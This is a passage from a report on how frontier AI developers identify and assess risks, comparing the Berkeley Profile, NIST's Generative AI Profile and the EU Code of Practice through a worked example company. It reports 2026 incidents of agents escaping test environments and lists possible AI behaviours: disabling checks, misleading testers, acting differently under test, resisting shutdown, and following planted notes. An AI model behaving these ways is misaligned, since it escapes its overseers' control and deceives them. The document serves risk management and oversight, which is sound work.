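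High-impact misuse can also happen before release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) names insider misuse and theft as ways an advanced model could cause harm before the public has access to it. An employee might also have a version with fewer restrictions than the one on sale. Anyone who steals the weights has the model without the company's filters and monitoring.

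Correlated failures can happen on a small scale within one company. If the example company uses the same model to write code, review it and design the tests, a single blind spot can affect all three steps. That is much less serious than simultaneous failures in hospitals and power stations, but the code might be used to contain the model.

The other placements are more convincing. Correlated bias, damage to democratic processes and labour disruption all require a model to be widely used. Physical harm requires the model to be connected to machinery. A company could do this in its own laboratory, but few developers of language models would do so before release.

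### Harm before release

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that AI can be dangerous before anyone uses it, because a loss of control could happen during training. In many other industries, the product becomes dangerous only when people start using it. They give the example of an aircraft, whose safety risks begin when it flies.

In 2026, this stopped being only a theoretical argument. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December on the basis of a Bloomberg story. A test environment is a computer set-up that is supposed to keep whatever an agent does away from the outside world. In these cases, outsiders were affected by a test. Nobody had to misuse a released product, and no release decision could have prevented it. (Lawyers disagree about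 whether the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests.)

The incidents show that a developer can cause a cyber incident while testing whether a model can cause one. They don't show how often agents escape, or that an escape would be catastrophic. A realistic test of hacking ability gives the model tools, a target and perhaps a network connection, so containment has to be ready before the first such test, which may be months before release. Barrett and colleagues already recommended, though in a footnote, isolating agentic systems with hazardous capabilities and limiting their internet access.

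Frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three ways internal use differs from use by customers: the model's configuration, its privileged access to company systems, and the high stakes of the work. The public can't see problems as they emerge, so companies don't face the pressure that makes them fix a faulty product. The paper also argues that most legal obligations begin only with external release. That claim is too strong for frontier developers today, because California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all deal with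 internal use to some extent.

Even the date of release can be unclear. A company might offer its model to a hundred vetted customers in March, to paying subscribers in May and to everybody in September. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and hosted access as strategies for different levels of risk. Here, misuse by strangers becomes possible in stages, and effects on the labour market might not show until well after September. The company could date its risks more accurately by who has access to the model and what the model can reach.

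### Other ways to sort risks

NIST's Generative AI Profile (*NIST AI 600-1*) treats lifecycle stage as one of four dimensions of risk. The stages are design, development, deployment, operation and decommissioning. The other three dimensions are the risk's scope (one model or system, one application, or a whole ecosystem), its source (the model, its inputs, its outputs or human behaviour) and its time scale (immediate or extended).

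These dimensions separate risks that the Berkeley lists group together. Barrett and colleagues class both a cyberattack by a customer and the loss of a million jobs as deployment risks, but the attack might take hours and the job losses years. A company could stop the attack by suspending an account, but it could not quickly reverse the job losses. NIST leaves developers to assign its twelve kinds of risk to stages.

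The suggested actions also cover some stages better than others. NIST says they mainly address the subjects its public working group focused on: governance, content provenance (evidence of where a text or image came from), testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. The Berkeley Profile probably has more advice on the period when only a developer's own staff use a model.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, sorts risks mainly by origin into risks inherent in the technology, risks from its application, and secondary effects of that application on society. These groups roughly follow a time sequence, since a flaw in a model precedes its use, and its use precedes any effect on employment. But an inherent flaw can cause harm at any point from training onwards, so the classification is more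 useful for deciding who should fix a problem than when to look for it.

### The Berkeley timetable

The Berkeley Profile gives its timetable under Govern 1.5, the subcategory on monitoring and periodic review. The timetable makes up for much of what is wrong with the two lists. High-impact misuse is on the deployment list, but Barrett and colleagues want developers to look for misuse at every major stage.

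They treat intended uses and misuses differently. A developer should identify potential uses by the planning and design stages at the latest, but should identify misuses during planning, data collection, design, training, testing, deployment, operation and decommissioning. This is probably because a company chooses the intended uses itself but discovers possible misuses only gradually. The developer should then revisit both lists at key milestones or at regular intervals of no more than a year, whichever comes first.

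A company that reviewed its list only once a year might release two or three frontier models between reviews. The words "whichever comes first" prevent this if the company defines its milestones sensibly. For the example company, the milestones should include the end of the main training run, the first test with internet access, the first internal use, and each widening of access after release.

Large models don't suit the short cycles of ordinary software development, in which a team might change a product every two weeks. Barrett and colleagues describe a slower sequence in which the developer trains the model, analyses it, customises it and analyses it again, perhaps repeating this several times before deployment. By analysis they mean stress tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and observation in simulated environments. For models near the frontier, developers should also identify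 risks again after training, because they can't take the model's actual capabilities into account until then.

After release, the company should keep gathering information from customers who explore the model and from monitoring the interface through which they use it. Before the next big training run, it should use what it has learned about the current frontier to reassess the risks. This timing is sensible because the company has not yet spent the money or created the more capable model, so it can respond to a troubling finding more easily than it could during training.

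### The case for working before training

Campos and colleagues recommend that developers do most risk management before the final training run starts. They argue that some measures, especially strong protection against model theft, take a long time to put in place, and that people who do the work long before release are under less commercial pressure to weaken safety measures to meet a deadline.

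In the planning phase, the developer identifies the known risks and describes step by step how each could lead to harm. It decides how much risk it will accept, which test results will count as warnings, and which safeguards each warning will require. The developer can do all of this before the model is finished. It can then use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the data and computation used to train it, to predict which warnings will occur.

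Suppose the example company has trained two smaller models, with 1.8 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 operations, and they solve 15 percent and 35 percent of a set of hacking tasks. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, the planned model will solve 55 percent. If the company has decided that any result above 50 percent requires much stronger protection of the weights, it knows before training that it will probably need this protection and can build it in time.

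Campos and colleagues say that a developer that does not build the protection in time must stop development until it does. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving the 50,000 chips in the earlier estimate idle would cost about $17 million a week. That cost gives managers a strong reason to reinterpret the threshold, which supports the argument for preparing early.

Developers can do only so much in advance, because two data points don't make a reliable trend and performance on a specific dangerous task can depart from a smooth curve. Campos and colleagues accept that developers must still measure capabilities throughout training and look for risks that nobody predicted. One of their examples is the length of text a model can take in at once. A developer might have assumed that a model could help with biological weapons only through knowledge from its training. If a user can paste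 in many papers, the model can acquire the knowledge while answering, and the earlier assessment is wrong.

The boundary has also become less clear. Their argument assumes a planning phase followed by a final training run, but some abilities may come from the reinforcement learning after that run. The example company should therefore repeat the planning exercise before each large round of later training.

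### Trigger points in the EU Code

Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories commit to assessing and reducing systemic risk along the entire lifecycle, including development before and after a model reaches the market. They must choose "trigger points" for light evaluations, such as automated tests, and justify the choice in their safety framework. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of training compute, a development stage, a change in who has access, an increase in the compute the model uses to answer, or a new tool. The light evaluations do not have to meet the Code's full quality standards.

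If the example model were trained at a steady pace over twelve weeks, it would use 1.5 × 10^25 operations per week and pass the EU's legal threshold on the fifth day. If the company ran a light evaluation each time the compute doubled, starting at about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, the evaluations would take place after roughly 5 days, 10 days, 3 weeks, 6 weeks and 12 weeks. The longest gap would be the last six weeks, when the model is at its most capable. A rule based only on doublings is therefore a poor choice, and the company should add a fixed interval, perhaps two weeks. Campos and colleagues also recommend combining compute with fixed intervals, mainly because new tools and better prompts can make a model more capable after training.

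A full assessment follows the ISO steps from identification to treatment, and starts again if the company has to add safeguards. The EU Code requires one at least before the model goes on the market. It requires another if something materially undermines the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, such as further training, a new tool, a serious incident or the discovery that an earlier test was misleading. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. For its most capable models on the market, it must also update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, twice as often as the Berkeley minimum. There are exceptions, such as for a model that has not changed.

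The Code requires the safety framework earlier than the full assessment. A signatory must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The AI Act allows two weeks for the notification, so the example company would have at most six weeks to finalise the framework after learning that its model will cross the threshold. Since it will learn this during planning, the framework should normally exist before training starts. The full assessment can wait until shortly before release, when the company might already have been using the model internally for two months.

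This gap is limited because signatories may continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and worrying results from a light evaluation should lead to a deeper one. But a light evaluation can miss things, and the incidents of 2026 happened in the period when a company may have done only light evaluations. The example company would do better to carry out a full assessment before its first internal use of the model and then update it for release. The Code lets it reuse whatever is still valid, so this approach should add only a modest amount of work.

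### The example model's risks by stage

The following table assigns the Berkeley factors to stages for the example model. The last column shows when a check would first be useful.

| Factor | Berkeley list | Before release | After release | First useful check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlated bias | Deployment | Little harm | Recruitment products from many suppliers reject the same group | Data collection |
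| Damage to trust or democracy | Deployment | Little harm | Customers mass-produce false news | Planning |
| Correlated failures | Deployment | The model writes and reviews the same faulty code | Products in several industries fail together | First internal use |
| High-impact misuse | Deployment | An employee or thief uses an unrestricted version | Customers get help with an attack | Planning, then during training |
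| Mis-specified goals | Deployment | The model disables a check to complete a task | Customers' agents pursue the wrong aim | Design of the training rewards |
| Physical harm | Deployment | None without machinery | A customer connects the model to a robot | Before any such connection |
| Labour disruption | Deployment | Confined to the company's own staff | Employers automate jobs | Planning, then usage data |
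| Manipulation and deception | Either | The model misleads testers | The model misleads users | During training |
| Self-improvement | Either | The model improves its training code or designs a successor | Less likely while the weights stay private | During training |
| Adaptive learning | Either | The model picks up faults from internal use | Users deliberately teach it bad behaviour | Design, when choosing whether it learns in use |
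| Agentic behaviour | Either | An agent leaves a test environment | An agent damages a customer's systems | Before the first test with tools |
| Situational awareness | Either | The model behaves well because it recognises a test | Its behaviour changes with real users | During training |

Barrett and colleagues name five factors that matter at either stage. For this model, correlated failures, high-impact misuse and mis-specified goals also need attention before release, bringing the total to eight of the twelve. Several of the remaining four also have an early check, because problems such as bias or a flood of false news are easier to prevent early than after they have appeared in the world.

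Some entries would change if the company planned to publish the model's weights. Outsiders could then modify the model on their own computers, and self-improvement after release would no longer depend on access to the company's systems. The company could also no longer withdraw the model, so any check postponed until after release would come too late to be of much use.

A company needs a plan for withdrawing a model even when the weights stay private, because a thief could still steal any copy it keeps. Under the EU Code, the duty to protect a model against theft lasts until the company securely deletes the weights or publishes them, unless a more capable model is already available for download. The misuse row in the table therefore remains relevant to the example company after it stops selling the model.

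## Identifying the risks

The twelve factors in the table above give a developer a starting point, but they are only headings. "High-impact misuse" doesn't specify who might misuse the example company's model, for what purpose, or which steps the model would help with. Risk identification means working out those details and looking for dangers that no published list contains. The company can estimate likelihood later. When people debate likelihood while identifying risks, they tend to drop those that sound improbable, including very rare catastrophes.

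### Choosing the team

Which risks a company identifies depends heavily on who looks for them. Under Govern 3.1, Barrett and colleagues recommend a team that includes outsiders and whose members come from different demographic backgrounds and disciplines. From inside the company, they want people from product development, operations, security, user experience, marketing and sales, law, policy and ethics, as well as researchers who know the model's limits. A salesperson, for example, may know that several debt collectors have asked for trial accounts, which an engineer would have no reason to find out.

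For scenarios with very large impacts, they suggest adding social scientists and historians, who may notice risks that come from the way an AI system interacts with society. Suppose accountancy firms give the example model all their routine bookkeeping, and it makes hardly any mistakes. Trainees used to learn the trade by doing that work, so fifteen years later the firms may have few senior accountants who can check the model. A security engineer would find nothing wrong with the model, but someone who has studied how earlier trades died out might raise the problem at the start.

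Under Govern 5.1, which covers outside feedback, Barrett and colleagues also name people developers could easily forget: workers who label training data, artists and authors whose work the developer has scraped, and people whose livelihoods the system changes. They repeat NIST's advice to involve national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks.

Even if NIST deletes Govern 3 in its current revision of the AI RMF, the practical argument for a mixed team will still hold, because similar people tend to think of similar accidents.

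### From uses to impacts

The Berkeley procedure under Map 1.1 starts with what people might do with the model. Applied to the example company, it looks roughly like this:

1. List the intended uses. The company expects customers to write software, answer enquiries and summarise documents.
2. Add other uses that it can reasonably foresee. People will ask the model for medical advice, whatever the terms of use say.
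3. Add misuses and abuses. For language models, Barrett and colleagues name disinformation, toxic or illegal content, and help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
4. For each entry, ask who could suffer. It might be the company itself, another organisation, an individual, a group or society as a whole.
5. Pass anything that could be severe to the closer assessment under Map 5.1.

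Step 4 takes the most work. For groups, the team looks especially at people vulnerable to disproportionate harm. Effects on society include damage to critical infrastructure, economic and national security, and democratic institutions, as well as polarisation, extremism, carbon emissions and the use of natural resources. For individuals, Barrett and colleagues provide questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The table adapts these questions to the example model.

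| Articles | Rights | A question about the example model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Equal treatment | Would recruitment software built on it rank equally good applicants differently by ethnic group? |
| 3 | Life and personal security | Could a clinic's assistant send home a patient who is having a heart attack? |
| 12 | Privacy | Could a police force use it to read and sort millions of private messages? |
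| 18 and 19 | Thought, religion and expression | Could a government use it to find and suppress religious or political posts? |
| 20 and 21 | Assembly and taking part in government | Could someone use it to identify the organisers of a protest? |
| 23 and 25 | Decent work and an adequate standard of living | Which jobs would employers stop filling? |

These questions are useful because they identify risks even when the model isn't malfunctioning. In the rows on privacy, expression and assembly, the model does exactly what its user wants, so a team that looked only for errors would miss all three risks.

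Under Map 1.3, Barrett and colleagues also have the team ask what objective the designers have given the system and what perverse behaviour it could encourage, a question they take from a 2021 paper by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner. If the example company rewards the model for answers that users rate highly, the model may learn to flatter them. No user intends this, so a list of uses and misuses would probably not include it.

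The developer can't carry out step 4 alone for every product that other companies build. Piorkowski and colleagues argue that which risks matter depends on the use. A false statement in a film review summary may annoy someone, while one in a contract summary could cost a client a lot of money. They therefore divide an AI application into six parts and identify the risks of each separately. The parts are the use case (such as hiring), the specific use, its context, the data, the model, and the prompt. The example company can identify the risks of its model and training data. A law firm that builds on the model can reuse those findings and add the risks of its own use.

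This division of labour agrees with a Berkeley principle under Govern 2.1 that each organisation should take on the tasks for which it has much better information than others. But the division works only if the developer passes on what it found. The developer also has to look for harms that arise across many customers at once, because the law firm can't see that four hundred other firms have the same problem.

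### The twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile

A company in a hurry can begin with somebody else's list. *NIST AI 600-1*, the Generative AI Profile, names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Confabulation: false statements that the model presents with confidence.
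- Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm.
- Data privacy: leaks or inferences of personal information.
- Environmental impacts, mostly from the computing that models need.
- Harmful bias and homogenisation: unequal treatment of groups, and outputs that become too alike.
- Human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much, too little, or becoming emotionally attached to it.
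- Information integrity: disinformation and the blurring of fact and opinion.
- Information security: help for attackers, and new weaknesses in the AI system itself.
- Intellectual property: copying of protected work.
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual images of children or of real people without their consent.
- Value chain and component integration: faults in data or software from suppliers that nobody can trace.

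A fixed list of risks is quick to use and makes companies easier to compare. If two developers both report on these twelve risks, a customer can compare the reports and see, for example, that one has nothing under privacy. The list also helps teams avoid missing risks outside their expertise, since security specialists might not otherwise think about copyright.

NIST's list omits loss of control and the labour market. Its headings are also so broad that "Information security" covers both a teenager who gets help guessing a password and a state that shuts down a power grid, which call for different safeguards. The list is one of many AI risk taxonomies, which, according to Piorkowski and colleagues, range from "top ten" lists to collections of thousands of entries, with little guidance on which entries apply to a given use.

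### Threat profiles

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) addresses the problem of broad headings by recommending that developers give more detail about fewer risks. The institute was part of NIST, and the document, numbered AI 800-1, was then in its second public draft. It covers only deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security. The first of its seven objectives, which has three practices, is to identify potential misuse before the developer builds the model.

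First, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do, using "proxy models" with similar capabilities that are already in use. It collects evidence on how often people misuse these models, how useful they are for dangerous tasks, and how well their safeguards work. Less similar models can also help. For example, if a weaker model already presents a misuse risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the stronger one. The example company could use its own previous model and two or three competing products. If the forecast remains uncertain and might call for stronger safeguards, the institute suggests measuring more often during development.

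The developer then writes threat profiles, each describing who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how much the model's capabilities matter for each task, and what harm results. One profile for the example model might describe a criminal gang that wants to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. The gang has to find a flaw in the hospital's software, write code that exploits it, deceive an employee, spread through the network, and collect the money without being caught. The model might help a great deal with the first two tasks, somewhat with the next two, and hardly at all with the last.

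The same capability can belong in several profiles. An intelligence service might also use the model to find software flaws, but it already employs experts and may want to hide in an electricity company's network for years. The model would save the service time but give the gang skills it lacks. Blocking beginners' questions might therefore hinder the gang but not the intelligence service.

The third practice, assessing the likelihood and impact of each profile, belongs to the next stage. The developer should also record why it thinks the list covers enough and how it will add new profiles.

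Threat profiles are more useful than risk headings because they show where a safeguard could interrupt the steps leading to harm, and where the model contributes little. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that public safety harms often also require physical equipment or distribution, and that attackers may already have better tools. But threat profiles assume an attacker, so they don't cover an agent that deletes a customer's backups by mistake or resists shutdown. The institute also admits that a developer may be unable to get the expertise it needs on chemical and biological weapons, where governments and specialists closely guard some information. Without that expertise, a company will write vague profiles for the worst cases.

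### The EU Code's procedure

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* combines a broad search with a short fixed list. Under Commitment 2, a signatory first compiles a list of risks that could be systemic, working from five overlapping types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also draw on the examples in Appendix 1, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination, the environment, the welfare of non-humans, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power.

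The company identifies risks using what it knows about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office or its scientific panel. It also gathers information that isn't tied to one model, from sources such as research literature, incident databases, market analyses, training data reviews and forecasts.

The second step is to examine the nature of each risk. Three characteristics from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk are essential: the link to high-impact capabilities, the effect on the EU market and the spread through the value chain. A risk is also more likely to count as systemic if it grows with capability, grows with the number of users, develops rapidly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm.

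The company then looks at the sources of each risk. Appendix 1 lists 14 capabilities, such as automating AI research, and 10 propensities, meaning things a model tends to do, such as inventing facts or colluding with other AI systems. It also lists 13 affordances and circumstances, including access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users. Two models with the same capabilities can therefore present different risks if only one can send emails.

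Suppose the example company is worried about a stock market crash because forty investment firms trade shares using agents built on its model. A crash would threaten economic security and happen quickly, and it could spread through the firms' connections. The risk arguably also depends on high-impact capabilities, because firms wouldn't trust a weak model with their money. Its sources include autonomy, tool use, poor coordination between AI systems, and the number of business users. The company should probably treat the risk as systemic.

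Whatever the analysis shows, the signatory must add four specified risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more harmful.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

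A company may conclude later that one of these risks is tiny for its model. It can't leave the risk off the list.

Finally, the signatory writes scenarios for every risk it has identified. In a stock market scenario, a false report about a bank appears, and the forty firms' agents all interpret it the same way and sell within minutes, before their human supervisors have read it. Other firms' software then reacts to the falling prices. Testers can use this scenario to design a test in which they show the model false reports and see whether separate copies make the same decision. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, so a company could meet the wording with one paragraph containing little detail for each risk.

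The most consequential judgement in the procedure is whether a risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities. A strict reading would let the company drop any harm that a weaker model could also cause, while a looser one would keep a harm that becomes much worse as models improve. One of the Code's recitals favours the looser reading, since it invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data are poor and calls for signatories to extrapolate current trends in adoption and development. The company therefore couldn't ignore job losses merely because few have occurred so far.

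### Searching without a list

Every method so far depends to some extent on what people have already thought of. Campos and colleagues also start with known risks. They recommend that a developer exclude a published risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and that the developer record the reason. The example model produces only text, so the company could exclude fake photographs with one sentence of explanation. It would have to restore the entry if it added image generation.

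Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming to find unknown risks. Testers explore the model without keeping to predefined categories, whereas in ordinary red teaming they act as attackers and try to make it do something specific, such as explain how to build a weapon. Testers still need a systematic method, relevant expertise, enough time and good access to the model. Campos and colleagues want both the company's own staff and outside groups to do this work, and they want developers to promise not to interfere with what the outside groups find.

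Suppose testers let the example model work in a shared folder for two weeks and find that it leaves notes for itself, which later sessions read and follow. An outsider who planted a note could give the model instructions for months. The testers would first check whether the behaviour is real and repeatable. If it is, they might draw a fishbone diagram, a chart that sorts an event's possible causes into branches, and consider the training data, the reward and the folder's permissions. If the problem still looked serious, specialists would analyse it in full. This triage lets testers report odd observations without triggering a full analysis each time.

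The developer then turns known and newly found risks into step-by-step models of harm. Campos and colleagues borrow two tools from nuclear power and aviation. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards. For the hospital's files to stay locked, the attackers must have got in and the backups must have failed, each of which has its own possible causes. An event tree starts with an early event, such as a gang obtaining working attack code, and follows what could happen next, depending on whether the hospital has updated its software and staff notice the intrusion.

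Open search can find risks that nobody has listed, which is a strong reason to use it on a model with new abilities. Its results are hard to compare, however, because two teams may explore different things. It also has no natural end, and finding nothing is weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears once in 10,000 ordinary conversations. Testers who hold 2,000 conversations have about an 18 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9999^2000). If customers then hold 100 million conversations a day, it will appear in about 10,000 of them. Good testers do better than this because they look in likely places, though they can't look everywhere.

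The two approaches work best in sequence. The company should go through the fixed lists first, since that takes little effort, and spend its testers' time on whatever the lists don't cover. When the testers find a risk, the company should add it to its own list for the next model.

### How broad the list should be

In a November 2025 update to their report, Bengio and colleagues found that company safety frameworks focus mainly on a few severe risks, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, although some developers consider more. The EU Code's fixed list of risks is only slightly longer.

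The academic literature covers a much broader range of risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 documents, selected from 1,452 unique results across three databases, and identifies 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. It also lists 50 sources of risk, such as automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily), races between developers, and "algorithmic monoculture", where many organisations depend on the same few models.

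The taxonomy shows what researchers write about, and Uuk and colleagues say they did not judge how plausible any of the risks are. This first version comes from a rapid reading of documents, many of them not peer-reviewed. The search terms included "existential risk" and "societal impact", so a wide range of results was to be expected. The entries are also of different kinds. "Governance" covers regulators failing to keep up, which makes other harms more likely but is hardly a harm in itself. Several of the 50 sources of risk also overlap. A developer can use the taxonomy to check for omissions, but it would be a poor guide to priorities.

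This taxonomy overlaps heavily with the EU Code. Eleven of its 13 categories have at least a rough counterpart among the Code's risk types, examples and four specified risks. The Code even mentions non-human welfare. Of the remaining two categories, the Code treats irreversible change as a characteristic of risks and omits governance. The practical dispute is therefore mostly about which risks a company must keep after its first broad list, and how much work it must do on each.

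Developers have good reasons to concentrate on a few risks. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model for its ability to help with a biological weapon, whereas economists can study AI's effects on employment without the developer's help. Weapons and cyberattacks can do enormous damage before anyone has time to respond, and the developer may be the only organisation able to prevent its model from contributing. Other laws already deal with discrimination, privacy and copyright. A long list of familiar harms might also go beyond what the AI Act requires.

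Another common reason for a short list is cost, but this is less convincing for large companies. If each risk needs three scenarios and each scenario takes a specialist two weeks, four risks would take 24 weeks of work and thirteen would take 78. A company that releases a model every four months would need about one and a half people for the short list and four or five for the long one. The example company, with revenue of $2 billion, can easily afford either. Testing costs much more than writing scenarios, but the company can decide on testing separately for each risk. A start-up with thirty employees has a better case for a short list.

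Those who favour a broad list of risks point to how systemic harm usually happens. Uuk and colleagues conclude from the literature that it is mostly cumulative, seldom has a single source, and resembles climate change more than a sudden accident. If so, a list of sudden disasters will miss most of it. They also argue that developers should bear responsibility for potential harms to society, which a company can't do without looking for them.

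A narrow list of risks can also reinforce itself, because researchers develop tests for the risks companies ask about, and companies then cite the lack of tests as a reason for leaving out other risks. Barrett and colleagues try to prevent this by telling developers to track important risks they can't yet measure.

Commercial interest may also influence the choice of risks. A company that sells software to replace clerks has little incentive to study what happens to clerks. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that developers seem selective even about the gravest dangers, citing a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. This could support either side, since companies that neglect four risks might neglect even more on a list of thirteen.

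The choice of these four risks is also open to dispute. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gave its participants a different set of four, also drawn from the AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, serious risks to public health and safety (including weapons), and harmful bias and discrimination. Loss of control was not among them. Before the Code was final, ACM Europe TPC, the European policy committee of an association of computing professionals, asked the drafters to stop treating automated AI research as a systemic risk. The final version no longer lists it as a separate risk, but keeps it as a source of risk and as part of the definition of loss of control.

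A broad list seems right at this stage, because writing down a risk takes little effort and forgetting one can lead to serious harm. The company can then study the severe and fast risks in depth. For the slow ones, it could appoint somebody to watch a few simple figures, such as how many job advertisements its largest customers publish, instead of running laboratory tests.

### Two procedures applied to the example model

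Suppose the example company gives the same eleven concerns to two teams. One follows Map 1.1 of the Berkeley Profile, and the other follows Commitment 2 of the EU Code.

| Concern | Berkeley Map 1.1 | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A beginner gets help making a pathogen | Listed as misuse | Always included |
| A gang locks a hospital's files | Listed as misuse | Always included |
| A campaign sends millions of voters personalised falsehoods | Listed as misuse | Always included |
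| An agent evades attempts to shut it down | Listed, then assessed under Map 5.1 | Always included |
| Trading agents all sell at once | Listed as an impact on society | Probably included |
| Entry-level office jobs disappear | Listed under the right to work | Probably included |
| Recruitment products reject the same ethnic group | Listed under equal treatment | Doubtful |
| Lonely users come to depend on the model | Listed as an impact on well-being | Doubtful |
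| Training uses a great deal of electricity | Listed as an environmental impact | Probably left out |
| A lawyer cites a court case that the model invented | Listed as an impact on an individual | A source of risk only |
| Customers sue the company | Listed as an impact on the company | Left out |

The Berkeley team keeps all eleven risks because Map 1.1 requires only that a risk be reasonably foreseeable. The other team keeps six, considers two doubtful and omits three.

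The two doubtful cases are discrimination and harm to public mental health. Much weaker models can cause both, so they may not meet the "specific to" condition. But the Code names both among its examples, so the team would need to explain carefully why it had dropped them. Job losses are easier to include, because a more capable model can take over more kinds of work.

Whether electricity use counts as a systemic risk is harder to decide than it looks, because the Code's examples also include the environment. If each of the 50,000 chips from the earlier estimate needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they draw 70 megawatts. Over twelve weeks they use about 141 gigawatt-hours, roughly as much as 13,000 American homes use in a year. This is a real harm, and the Berkeley team is right to record it. But it is hard to argue that one training run significantly affects the EU market or that the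 harm spreads through the value chain. The combined electricity use of all AI companies might qualify, but neither procedure gives a single developer a good way to assess a harm to which it contributes only a small part.

The teams disagree in a different way about the invented court case. The Berkeley team records the harm to the lawyer's client straight away. The Code treats a tendency to invent facts as a possible source of systemic risk, so the second team would return to it if hospitals or courts came to rely on the model.

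Using only the Berkeley list would leave the company with eleven entries of very unequal importance, which it would still have to prioritize. The Code's list would give it better scenarios but for fewer risks, and the company might forget the client. A sensible company would use the longer list as its master list and mark the entries that also need the Code's full treatment. Neither team would have found the notes in the shared folder, because someone had to work with the model directly to find them.

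### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is probably to copy a published list of risks. A company takes NIST's twelve headings or the Code's four and writes a general paragraph under each. The simplest check is to ask whether the text would be equally true of a competitor's model. If it would, the company hasn't yet identified the risks of its own model. Copied lists also go out of date, so a company still using one from the January 2025 Berkeley guidance may give too little thought to agents.

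Risk lists miss harms that build up gradually because teams often begin by asking what the worst thing that could happen is. People answer with an event, rather than a gradual change such as trainee accountants learning a little less each year. Teams should therefore also ask what would be different after ten years if the model worked well and everybody used it.

Some teams remove a risk from the list because the company already has a safeguard against it. This confuses identifying a risk with treating it. If a team leaves biological weapons off the list because the model refuses questions about them, nobody will notice the omission when a user finds a way around the refusal. The risk should stay on the list with the safeguard beside it.

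The process can also fail because of the people involved. In its advice on Map 1.1, which Barrett and colleagues repeat, NIST warns of confirmation bias, groupthink, funding bias and relying too much on numbers. If the head of the product speaks first and says that the model is basically a better search engine, the group will probably list the risks of a search engine. Having everyone write down their own list before the discussion takes little effort and makes this less likely.

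## Estimating risks and deciding whether to proceed

The example company's master list of risks ranges from a lawyer citing an invented court case to a beginner getting help making a pathogen. To decide whether to proceed, the company has to estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, then compare the result with a limit.

### Rating the size of a harm

Under Map 5.1 of the Berkeley Profile, developers rate each impact on a scale that includes catastrophes. Barrett and colleagues published such a scale in their 2022 paper, adapted from a NIST guide to security risks in information systems. The last column of the table shows how the scale's five levels apply to the example model.

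| Level | Effect | Harm to individuals | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | Negligible | Negligible | A summary misspells a name |
| Low | Limited | Minor | A customer misses a tax deadline and pays a small fine |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant, but without deaths or life-threatening injuries | A clinic's assistant delays a patient's treatment by a week |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Deaths or life-threatening injuries | The assistant sends home a patient who then dies of a heart attack |
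| Very high | Several severe or catastrophic effects | As for High, but more than one such effect | A gang shuts down hospitals in several cities |

The scale also covers harm to organisations. An impact is High if a company suffers a major financial loss or can no longer perform one of its main functions. A lawsuit that cost the example company $500 million would therefore get the same rating as a patient's death. The company should rate harm to itself separately, or its managers may spend most of their time on lawsuits.

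The top of the scale is also very wide. An attack on hospitals that kills 20 people and an engineered disease that kills 2 million could both rate Very high, though the second kills 100,000 times as many people. The Profile suggests following the rating with a quantitative estimate, such as the number of deaths or years of healthy life lost. Even a rough estimate would distinguish these two cases.

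Harms that accumulate are easy to underrate. One rejected job application is a Low impact, so the team should rate correlated bias by its total effect. A small annual risk can also add up to a large one if the model stays in use. A disaster with a 1 percent chance per year has about an 18 percent chance of happening within twenty years (1 − 0.99^20). For this reason, the 2022 paper suggests asking whether any rating would change if the team looked beyond the next year.

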